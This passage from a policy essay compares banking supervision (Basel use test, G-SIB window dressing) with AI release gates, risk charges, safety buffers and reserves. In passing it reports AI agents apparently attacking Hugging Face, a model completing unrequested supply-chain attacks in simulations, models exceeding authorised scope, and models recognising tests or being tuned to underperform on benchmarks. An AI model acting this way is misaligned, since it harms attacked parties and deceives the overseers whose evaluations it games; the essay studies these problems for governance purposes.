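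Harm can also occur before permission is withdrawn. OpenAI realised only a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended that its own agents had probably carried it out, so even a power to suspend the model within an hour would have come too late to stop that attack, though it might have prevented a second one. APRA also acted only after the traders had lost the money, but National Australia Bank could cover the loss from its own funds. A catastrophe caused by an AI model may leave no chance to learn from the first failure. The events that end a permission should therefore include early signs of trouble, such as missing logs or monitoring that misses a staged attack, as well as actual damage.

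Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on a model. A hospital or bank that has built its software around one model cannot replace it quickly, and the regulator will hear from all such customers when it considers an order. In June, the government restored access for defenders of critical infrastructure before everyone else, partly because cutting them off from a security tool creates a danger of its own. A regulator can limit the disruption by requiring developers to keep an older, approved model running as a substitute, and by having large customers test switching to it. Developers have sometimes paused models themselves, which avoids the legal dispute but leaves the decision with the company. Fixed terms also help, since a customer who knows that a permission expires in six months has a reason to plan for its loss.

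## Making the risk assessment govern the release decision

A supervisor can check a firm's risk estimate, set a minimum for it or withdraw permission to use it, but none of this makes the firm act on the estimate. Bank regulators therefore added the use test, which requires that a model accepted for regulation also guide the bank's own decisions.

### The use test in Basel II

Under paragraph 444 of Basel II, a bank's ratings and its estimates of default and loss must play an essential role in how the bank approves loans, manages risk, allocates capital internally and governs itself. A bank may not build a rating system just to qualify for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach and then use it only to fill in the regulator's formula.

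The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) gives the reasoning. A bank that uses an estimate only to calculate its capital requirement gains from a low figure and has little reason to keep it accurate. If the bank also uses the estimate to set interest rates and lending limits, a figure that is too low makes it lend too cheaply to weak borrowers and lose money. Staff who rely on the figure are also more likely to notice when it is wrong.

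The bank has to prove that it passes the use test. Supervisors look for evidence in its planning, in its daily lending (including prices, limits and staff pay) and in its reports to managers. The estimate need not be the main influence on any of these. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* also requires a bank to have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years before it qualifies. The committee's *Credit risk* (2026) restates the 2006 guidance with few changes, so the use test is still policy.

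### One estimate or two

A bank may have good reasons to use different figures for different purposes. The capital formula uses the probability of default (PD) within one year, but a bank pricing a five-year loan needs the probability over all five. A PD of 0.5% a year adds up to about 2.5% over five years, so a bank that reports 0.5% and prices the loan on 2.5% is consistent. If it prices the loan on 4.9%, it is assuming about 1% a year, twice what it told the regulator. It may expect the borrower to weaken over time, or it may be keeping one estimate for itself and another for the regulator. The German banks that charged more interest on loans they reported as safer may also have kept separate estimates.

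The Basel Committee lets banks use different figures for capital and internal purposes if they document the differences and show that they are reasonable. In *Use and experience tests* (2024), Britain's supervisor, the PRA, also expects a bank's ranking of borrowers for capital purposes to play an essential role in its internal rankings. A bank can more easily justify giving one company two different probabilities of default than ranking it safer than another company for capital purposes but riskier internally.

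Forcing a bank to use a single figure for both capital and lending decisions can make the figure worse for each. Suppose a company's probability of default averages 1% over the business cycle but has risen to 2% in a recession. Using 2% for everything raises the bank's capital requirement sharply just when it needs to keep lending, while using 1% leads it to charge too little for new loans. Sawyer's *Bread and buffers*, a Risk.net editorial from the aftermath of the financial crisis, warned that regulators were pushing banks towards long-run averages for capital while bankers still wanted current figures for their own decisions. Regulators had spent ten years trying to close that gap.

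The use test also made the rules more complicated. *The regulatory framework*, a 2013 discussion paper from the Basel Committee, reports that because regulators tied the rules to banks' internal methods, the rules became more complex as those methods did. A large bank might use hundreds of models to calculate its capital.

The most serious weakness is that people inside a firm may want a number to be wrong. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit for four days in a row because of very large derivative positions. It responded by switching to a new VaR model on 30 January, and its reported VaR appeared to fall by half, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case on the losses that followed. The bank soon found that it had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one. The office was certainly using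 VaR, since the number limited its trading, but that gave its managers an interest in a lower number.

### What the test would mean for a release

A developer's assessment of an AI model governs the decision to release it only if three things are true:

1. Some result that the assessment could realistically have produced would have changed the decision.
2. The result reached the people deciding before they decided.
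3. If they went against the assessment, they recorded who did so and why.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done with a different test result. The best available evidence is a rule the developer wrote before the tests, such as "if outside biologists get past the filters within two weeks, we delay the release". Past decisions are also evidence, though a developer that has never delayed a model may have fixed every problem in time.

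The results of a risk assessment need to arrive before the release decision becomes hard to reverse. If a developer has already announced a launch date and signed contracts with customers, a result that arrives the day before launch is too late to have much influence. Overriding an assessment can be reasonable, for instance when a test was faulty, but if the developer doesn't record the override, nobody can judge whether the reason for it was good.

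The Basel Committee's reasoning applies less well to AI than to lending. A bank that misjudges its borrowers loses its own money, but most of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on other people. Using its risk assessment in its own decisions gives a developer a strong reason to measure accurately only where an error would also hurt its business.

### Five release decisions

The clearest recent case of a test result changing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). However, an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so the case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that paying customers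 would never notice, such as help with biological weapons. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had also put the company under public pressure.

OpenAI's assessment of the earlier GPT-6 Astra affected how it released the model, but not whether it did. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cyberattacks, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It placed Astra at that level on 1 September and began the release two days later. Only a small group of testers was to get the full cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Those limits suggest that the finding influenced the release. But OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework at the time,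 and a rule does not constrain a decision if the developer can rewrite it after learning the result. An examiner would therefore need to know when the rule was last changed as well as when the model was tested.

Astra also comes closest to a documented case of a developer releasing a model despite an adverse finding. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version with its cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises a target through software it relies on, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the exercise. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3% (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). OpenAI had released Astra more than three weeks earlier, on 3 September, but the report's publication date does not show when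 the company learned of the result. If it knew before the release, it should have recorded why it went ahead, perhaps because the released version has filters. If it learned later, the test could not have influenced the release.

Meta's delay of a Muse model is harder to assess. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that the company had held the model back over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The example supported his suggestion that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Without knowing what any assessment found, what threshold applied and the dates involved, an outsider cannot tell whether an assessment caused the delay or whether it was an ordinary delay explained in a way that reflects well on Meta.

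Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that should describe its tests, although it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argues that without mandatory reporting the public had no assurance that Google had tested the model for dangers before releasing it. Google may still have finished the tests before the release and published the results late. A dated internal record would have shown whether it did.

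Anthropic's biological tests determined the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, but the link between the company's misalignment rating and its releases is less clear. The September releases went ahead even though the rating had just risen, which may have been right, since a low risk can be acceptable. The rating governs releases only if some higher rating would block one, and Anthropic would have to say in advance which rating that is.

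### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An alarming risk assessment that would once have been enough to stop development is therefore no longer enough on its own.

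Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer may make the world less safe. Its rivals would carry on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the paused developer would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. A footnote in version 2.1 had already made a smaller exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without adequate protections.

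Ayobami criticised that footnote in April 2025. He found the position understandable for a company under competitive pressure, but thought it showed that safety decisions could become reactive and strategic under self-regulation. He thought competing companies should not have the power to make those decisions. His objection applies more strongly to version 3.0, whose exception covers the pause itself. The news site Transformer reported the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

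The weakness of the new condition is clearest when two developers are level. Suppose each concludes that its next model is too dangerous for its safeguards. Under a rule like Anthropic's, neither has to pause because neither has a significant lead, even though both would be safer if both paused. Each developer also judges its own lead with incomplete information about its rivals, and has a commercial reason to think it small.

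There are two arguments for the change, although neither restores the link between a bad result and a pause. If Anthropic would have broken an unconditional pledge as soon as it became expensive, the pledge was not governing its decisions either, and outsiders were wrong to rely on it. Version 3.0 also introduced published roadmaps and risk reports, which make Anthropic's assessments easier to criticise. A bank regulator sets a minimum level of capital for all banks, so one bank cannot go below it because a rival has underestimated its own risks, but a developer acting alone cannot impose such a minimum on its competitors.

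### When the law makes a promise binding

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which must cover how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty. In Europe, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to implementing their frameworks and to proceeding with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is close to a use test, although each developer writes its own criteria for "acceptable".

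Making promises binding gives developers a reason to promise less. Consider two sentences that a developer might put in its framework:

- "We will not release a model that scores above 40% on this test until three outside teams have each failed for two weeks to defeat its filters."
- "We will apply appropriate safeguards to models that present significant risk."

A developer that writes the first sentence breaks the law if it gives one team only ten days, while a developer that writes the vaguer second sentence can defend almost any release. Before such laws, a company that broke a precise promise risked little more than embarrassment. Now a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, so lawyers will advise companies to keep their promises vague.

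Vague wording was common even when frameworks were purely voluntary. Ayobami points to Meta's framework, which rated a model's risk "high" if it gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe and "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one. Two honest assessors could disagree about what either phrase means. Companies can also limit legal risk by writing a separate document for the regulator. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic has one framework for SB 53 and another of its own. A bank supervisor would ask which of the two actually determines the company's decisions.

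Bank regulators avoid much of this problem because they prescribe what a rating system must contain. A bank needs at least seven grades for companies that have not defaulted, and its written definitions must be clear enough for an outsider to replicate its ratings. An AI law could likewise require a developer's framework to be clear enough that an outsider with the test results would put a model in the same category as the developer did. The regulator could check this by giving the same file to several assessors and seeing whether they agree.

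Ayobami would go further and have the regulator define the risk levels, illustrate each with tasks that a model at that level can perform, and set the consequence of each level in advance. For example, a developer could not release a model at his third level until safeguards had reduced the danger to a medium level. Developers could no longer benefit from making vague promises, because the regulator would write the rules. But the regulator would need to know enough to write good ones, and Wills doubts that governments do yet.

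### What an examiner could inspect

An examiner can learn a lot about whether assessments govern decisions from records, without running any tests. The Basel rules already require banks to keep most of the relevant kinds.

| Record | What the Basel rules ask of banks | What an examiner could check at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Each rating's date, method and key data, and the person or model responsible for it | Whether the rule came before the test and the test before the decision |
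| Board minutes | The board or its committee approves the material parts of the rating process and hears of major exceptions | Whether directors saw the unfavourable findings, and how long they had to read them |
| Override logs | The bank identifies each override and tracks how overridden ratings turn out | Who released or expanded a model against advice, and what happened afterwards |
| Budgets and pay | Estimates play a part in planning, in allocating resources and in judging staff | Whether spending on security and monitoring rises with the stated risk, and whether managers earn bonuses for launching on time |

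Budgets are useful evidence because a company rarely spends money on a danger it doesn't believe exists. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, an examiner could have asked which staffing plans, security projects or release dates changed as a result. If nothing had changed, Anthropic might have had a good explanation, such as that its protections were already sufficient for the higher rating. A developer that tells the regulator a risk is negligible while spending heavily to contain it would also have to explain the discrepancy.

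Tracking overrides can show whether managers or assessors have the better judgement. Suppose a developer makes 40 decisions about releases and internal permissions in a year, and managers override the assessors in 10 of them. If safeguards later fail in 4 of those 10 cases but in only 3 of the other 30, the assessors' warnings look well founded. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time, so the examiner should investigate the cases rather than treat the figures as proof.

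A developer could fabricate such records or hold its real discussions elsewhere. It could also soften the assessment before entering it in the decision record, so that managers never have to override it. The examiner should therefore be as suspicious of a log with no overrides as of one with many, and should collect early drafts and interview the people who wrote them.

The three-year track record required of banks would need adapting for AI developers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days. At that rate, three years would cover only about ten releases, and the early models would be obsolete by the end. A regulator could instead ask for a minimum number of past decisions, counting internal permissions and major updates as well as releases.

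### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors can follow a company's decisions all year, unlike an examiner who visits from outside. They work within the company, check whether its risk management works, and report to the board of directors instead of to senior managers. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains this arrangement using the "three lines" model common in finance. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal audit checks both groups without taking part in their work. In a bank, internal audit or an equally independent team must review the rating system at least once a year.

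Schuett expects internal audit to find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and give employees somewhere to report concerns. Without it, directors depend for information on the managers whose plans they are supposed to judge. He also notes that audits slow the company down, that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice.

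Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone currently checks whether developers comply with their own frameworks. Outside testers mostly examine particular capabilities and safeguards. They compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance, which includes release gates and overrides. A model audit gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive and soon out of date. A governance audit is cheaper and stays valid longer, because a company changes its decision procedures less often than its models. It is well suited to checking whether assessments govern decisions, but it cannot establish that the assessments are correct.

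A developer might release three models between yearly audits, so a yearly audit would come too late to affect most release decisions. Gomez and colleagues consider more frequent and even continuous audits, and a mixed team in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor can then restrict the most sensitive technical information to a few people. The European code already requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or a similar body, but it lets them decide who does the work.

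Internal auditors would be most useful to a regulator that could read their reports and speak to them without managers present. If the chief auditor's pay and career depend on the chief executive, the reports may be as guarded as any other internal document. The board should therefore appoint and dismiss the chief auditor, and the regulator should hear of any dismissal.

### Models that never have a release date

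Requiring a result before the decision assumes that the decision happens at a definite moment, which may not be true for a model that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper describe how developers can keep retraining such a model and connecting it to other systems without producing the fixed versions that customers demand. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let the model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs.

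The American state laws cover internal use only loosely. Developers in California and New York must summarise their internal use every quarter and review their frameworks every year. Neither law defines what counts as using a model "extensively" or which changes between reports require a new disclosure. A model could gain access to a company's training systems in January, and officials might not learn of it until the April summary.

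A developer could create the missing decision points by treating each new permission as a small release. Before an agent first gets access to the internet, the company's main code or the system that starts training runs, someone would have to record the assessment, the safeguards and who approved the step. A substantial retraining or a connection to another agent would also require a new decision. Software can enforce part of this by blocking access until the record exists, which also gives examiners a log with reliable dates.

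Such records would slow research, and staff would soon approve routine requests without reading them, so the developer should reserve the records for permissions that would let a model do serious damage before anyone could intervene. A developer that withholds a model from customers because the model does not stay within its authorised scope still has to decide whether its own staff may use it, and customers will not notice if it decides badly.

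## Capital charges and deployment gates

A bank's risk estimate can guide thousands of lending decisions because the result is an amount of money, whereas an AI developer's assessment usually results in a yes or a no.

The capital requirement rises with the estimated risk, so it puts a price on each extra loan. It also provides money to absorb the loss if the borrower defaults. A bank may lend even to a company close to collapse as long as it holds enough capital.

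A deployment gate is a yes-or-no condition that a model must meet before the developer releases it or uses it internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies. A gate can prevent a dangerous release or use, but it doesn't charge the developer for risks below the threshold or require it to set money aside.

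Developers are far from producing a risk estimate that could support a capital charge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes estimates of the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes the company's approach as in its "early stages".

### What understating the risk is worth

Suppose a regulator could score a model's risk in points. Under a charge, the developer pays 1 million per point. Under a gate, it may release the model only if the score is below 100, and the release is worth 500 million. The table shows what the developer gains by reporting a score 10% below the true one. All the figures are invented.

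| True score | Reported score | Saving under the charge | Gain under the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 4 million | 0 |
| 95 | 85.5 | 9.5 million | 0 |
| 105 | 94.5 | 10.5 million | 500 million |
| 115 | 103.5 | 11.5 million | 0 |
| 150 | 135 | 15 million | 0 |

Under the charge, the developer always saves 10% of its bill. Under the Basel formula, the saving varies, and lowering the probability of default (PD) from 1% to 0.9% on the loan in the earlier example saves only about 4% of the capital.

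Under the gate, the same understatement helps the developer only if the true score lies between 100 and 111, where it allows a launch that would otherwise be blocked. More generally, if the threshold is T and the developer understates its risk by a share u, it gains only when the true score is at least T and below T / (1 − u).

Suppose a deployment gate blocks models that score above 100, and examiners see only the reported score. If they can rule out understatements of more than 10%, any model reported below 90 must be under the threshold, so they should concentrate on reports between 90 and 100. Under a capital charge they can't narrow their checks this way, because every developer gains from reporting a lower score, and those with the largest risks gain most.

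The larger the error that could escape notice, the further below the threshold examiners have to check reports closely. If the threshold is 100 and a developer could halve its score undetected, they would have to check every report between 50 and 100. For misalignment, a model that recognises tests could hide most of its bad behaviour, so its true score might be above the threshold even if its reported score is very low. Focusing on reports near the threshold therefore saves more work for biological capabilities, which outsiders can measure fairly well.

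Fines would also have to be much larger under a gate. If examiners catch one false report in five, the fine must be at least four times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. For the model with a true score of 105, the minimum fine is 42 million under the charge and 2 billion under the gate. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches 2 billion only for a company with a turnover of at least about 67 billion.

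The charge and the gate also reward different safety work. Reducing a model's score from 150 to 120 saves its developer 30 million under the charge but gains nothing under the gate. A developer at 40 could let its score rise to 99 without penalty under the gate. But the charge would not stop the model that scores 150, because the developer would pay 150 million for a launch worth 500 million.

### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

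Bank regulators have seen how firms behave near regulatory thresholds. The Basel rules require extra capital from global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. Regulators use year-end figures to score the largest banks on 13 indicators and sort them into "buckets". Moving into a higher bucket raises a bank's capital requirement by 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

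Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022, comparing those near a bucket threshold with those further away. The two groups behaved much alike before the surcharge took effect in 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold cut their derivatives contracts significantly more at the end of the year, even though these contracts make up only 6.67% of a bank's score. Naylor and colleagues attribute around half of the total year-end fall in the contracts' face value, or about 30 trillion euros, to the surcharge.

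Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that G-SIBs cut the relevant exposures by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early in the new year.

The Financial Services Forum, a trade association for large American banks, disagrees. Its *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* compares the third- and fourth-quarter scores of G-SIBs and other banks, and argues that a change common to both groups cannot be window dressing because the other banks have no surcharge to avoid. But a bank just below the lowest bucket has a strong reason to stay there, and the ECB (2023) names avoiding G-SIB status as one possible motive for reducing the score. Seasonal habits also would not explain why banks near a threshold began to behave differently after 2016.

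The year-end figures can be accurate because the banks do hold fewer contracts on that day, so a rule against false reporting would not help. An AI developer could similarly test an early version of a model, or test it without the tools that customers will later connect to it, and report the results truthfully. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a developer might also calibrate a model to do badly on the benchmarks that decide its legal classification, and compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains how a developer could stay below a compute threshold by training a large model, never selling it, and using it to teach a smaller one.

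In 2019 the Basel Committee responded to similar behaviour around the leverage ratio by making banks disclose averages of daily figures for some short-term lending, as well as quarter-end figures. Averages would suit AI less well, because a model that is dangerous for only a week may still do its damage in that time. A regulator could instead choose when to test and count the highest score.

### Mehta's safety buffers

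Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a system between a capital charge and a deployment gate, in which a model's measured risk determines how tightly the developer must control it. The system has three measures and is designed for models that developers use internally.

**Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR)** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

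C is the computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one. Both range from 0 to 1. A powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum R for models above a certain capability.

**Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH)** adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model:

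CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

For each group of testers, h is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence and α is a weight for access. α is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune the model (train it further), 0.4 for queries with a raised usage limit and 0.2 for ordinary queries.

**The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS)** measures how consistently the model behaves safely under adversarial prompts and in long tasks, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

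Mehta works through an invented Model X, a research agent that about 400 staff use. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools but cannot deploy code on its own. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to a system that feeds the company's products. The central estimate is

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

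Mehta uses the upper ends of the ranges, so that a developer that reveals less gets a higher score:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25.

In the example, the top tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X is in it. The next step is to count the testing:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
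| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and scores 0.62, because its behaviour deteriorates in long tasks. The developer therefore has to isolate the model from most of the network, block it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and commission more outside testing. Skipping tests lowers the CRTH, which tightens the controls.

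Controls normally follow recent averages over weeks or a few quarters. Controls tighten immediately if a dangerous-capability test result crosses a preset threshold. Requirements also rise when capabilities advance quickly across the industry, and the most important developers always face stricter requirements.

Mehta's buffer consists of work and restrictions, so it provides testing, audits and time, but no fund for victims. The developer supplies most of the data, which Mehta would have a government coordinator review. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive reports, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate them. Neither can compel such reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

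The example also shows how much a model's tier depends on judgement. If the upper estimate of reach were 0.19 instead of 0.25, ECAR would be 4.8 × 10^25 and Model X would leave the top tier. Mehta attributes the model's top-tier placement to the developer's partial disclosure of the agent's tools. But even if full disclosure fixed autonomy at 0.70, ECAR would be 5.25 × 10^25, so the developer would also have to narrow the range for reach to leave that tier. To limit disputes over scores, Mehta wants standard tables for scoring both factors, publication of the developer's score next to the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

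The relative scales are a more serious weakness. If a rival deployed a model twice as widely as today's leader, Model X's reach would fall from 0.15 to 0.075 and its ECAR would halve, even though Model X had not changed. If every developer's agents became more autonomous together, no autonomy score would rise. The part of Mehta's index of industry-wide surges that depends on total ECAR would therefore not reflect the change, though it might show up in the threshold crossings and benchmark trends that the index also counts. A fixed scale would be safer for deciding one model's controls.

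A model may get a good robustness score because it recognises the test, which is a familiar problem. Mehta admits that the system could import "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that make the approach work there, and answers that the measures need trials before anyone relies on them.

### Reserves set by token revenue

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposes on the forum LessWrong that developers hold money in reserve. The reserve would be a share of token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text a model processes and produces. His percentages are illustrative.

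| Tier | Model and its safety evidence | Outputs that can be formally proved correct | Reserve, share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised, with verified limits on its outputs | More than 80% | 1–3% |
| 2 | General frontier model, tested and attacked by outsiders | Some | 5–10% |
| 3 | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning nobody can verify | Few or none | 20–35% or more |

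Chatwell wants independent alignment researchers to produce and check the measurements, because a developer's own researchers receive its shares as pay. He expects investors to put a lower value on companies with large reserves, which would give managers a reason to make their models easier to verify before expanding them. He prefers a reserve to fines because he doubts that developers would set money aside for a fine they might never have to pay.

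A reserve costs a developer much less than the amount it holds. A tier 3 developer with 10 billion in token revenue would hold 2 to 3.5 billion. The developer still owns this money, so the cost is the extra return that shareholders demand on it. At 5 percentage points a year, as in the earlier bank examples, that is 100 to 175 million, or 1% to 1.75% of revenue. Moving to tier 2 would save between 50 and 150 million a year.

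Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. The developer sells no tokens from Model X, so it would hold no reserve against it, even though Mehta's system puts the model in the top tier. A developer that gives away its model's weights would also hold no reserve. Other developers could reduce theirs by charging for subscriptions or consulting instead of tokens, unless the rule covered all income from the model.

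The share of provable outputs could also mislead, because a developer could raise it by having the model do more simple arithmetic without making its other outputs any safer. Chatwell accepts that formal proof is not the same as alignment and would combine it with attacks by testers and studies of behaviour. Most frontier models would probably still be in tier 3, because much of what they produce, such as advice or research plans, has no formal proof of correctness. Their developers would then face similar percentages and gain little from being somewhat safer than a rival.

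### When money cannot repair the loss

A reader of Chatwell's proposal objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Holding capital in reserve cannot undo a harm such as a pandemic. Mehta makes the related point about his own system that a central bank can lend to banks that run short of cash in a financial crisis, but nobody could do the equivalent once a misaligned AI system had spread.

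Chatwell agrees that the non-financial risks matter more, but replies that money is the part policymakers can control, and "probably the only stick they have to hand". Governments can also restrict or suspend a model, so a charge is not their only option. But he is right that a charge can influence a developer even if the money never compensates anyone. Suppose the developer of the model that scores 150 could reduce the score to 120 for 20 million. A fee of 1 million per point would make that worthwhile, because the developer would save 30 million in fees.

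A reserve influences a developer's decisions less than a fee of the same size. Holding 30 million less in reserve saves only 1.5 million a year, so the developer would need more than 13 years to recover the 20 million it spent. A reserve would have to be many times larger to have the same influence as a fee.

Money held in the reserve against a loss also cannot be spent on safeguards, but a fee could pay for them. Model X lacks 412 weighted hours of testing, which fully independent testers with full access could supply in 412 actual hours. At an assumed 500 dollars an hour, that would cost 206,000 dollars. A fee of 1% on 10 billion dollars of revenue would pay for 200,000 such hours. That is probably far more than the world's few qualified testers could work, so some of the money would be better spent on training new ones.

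Nobody knows what the fee for a catastrophic risk should be. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion at a one in a thousand chance and $10 billion at one in a hundred. Existing evidence cannot show which chance is right, and a fee that is too low lets the developer buy permission to go ahead. Under a gate, the same uncertainty can be a reason to wait. Reserves are therefore not an adequate substitute for a gate, but there is still a good case for fees on the risks that remain after a model has passed one.

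A fee can also help determine who passes a deployment gate. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider pays for a licence whose value grows as evidence of compliance accumulates. One experiment concerned image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird. With a fee of 15, the compliant provider's licence reached the maximum value of 250, while the non-compliant provider's was never worth as much as the fee. A provider that knew its system was non-compliant would therefore have no reason to apply. The scheme works for faults that show up in a few hundred samples, but not for the rarest and worst ones.

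### Graded access

A developer can choose a level of deployment between full release and none by varying who uses a model, what it may connect to and how much it may do. OpenAI did this in August 2026 while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and more monitoring.

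Some graded controls work like a capital charge. OpenAI's monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, so its total cost rises with each additional task an agent performs. Unlike a reserve, this money pays directly for detecting problems.

Grading also reduces the reward for a slightly false report. Suppose the regulator divides the 500 million launch into five stages of access, each worth 100 million, and a model loses one stage at each of the scores 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. A developer that reports 94.5 instead of 105 now gains 100 million, compared with 500 million under the single gate. But there are now five thresholds to watch. A developer with a true score of 150, which gained nothing from a 10% understatement under the single gate, can now report 135 and gain a stage.

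Current safety frameworks include many rules about what developers must do as capabilities rise, but few about which customers may get those capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using the same thresholds and tests to assign customers to access tiers. A hospital's security team might then get help that the general public does not.

Early stages of a deployment can provide evidence for later ones. If 3,000 users have access for a month without a serious incident, the rule of three suggests that fewer than one such user in 1,000 would cause one in a month. But the first users are usually vetted, so their record is weak evidence of what criminals will do when they get access later.

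Limits on use help most when harm grows with volume. A cap on requests can slow someone who wants to attack thousands of computers, but it does not help if a single answer supplies the missing step for a weapon, or if an agent escapes during its first task. Those dangers need a gate, which for an escaping agent must come before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

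On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a series of gates for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The first would depend on whether they can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

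Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so it could show early that a developer is approaching a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator would need to run the measurement itself, on text the developer has not seen, before trusting a report that a model was just below the threshold.

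## Who bears the loss when the estimate is wrong

Charges and gates both give a firm a reason to understate its risks. But a firm that bears the losses from its own mistakes also has a reason to estimate those risks correctly, which was part of the case for letting banks use internal models. If a bank underestimates how many borrowers will default, its owners lose money before anyone else does, so they should want an accurate model even without a supervisor. This argument holds only if the owners bear most of the loss and the managers who run the model share in it.

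### How a bank's losses reach other people

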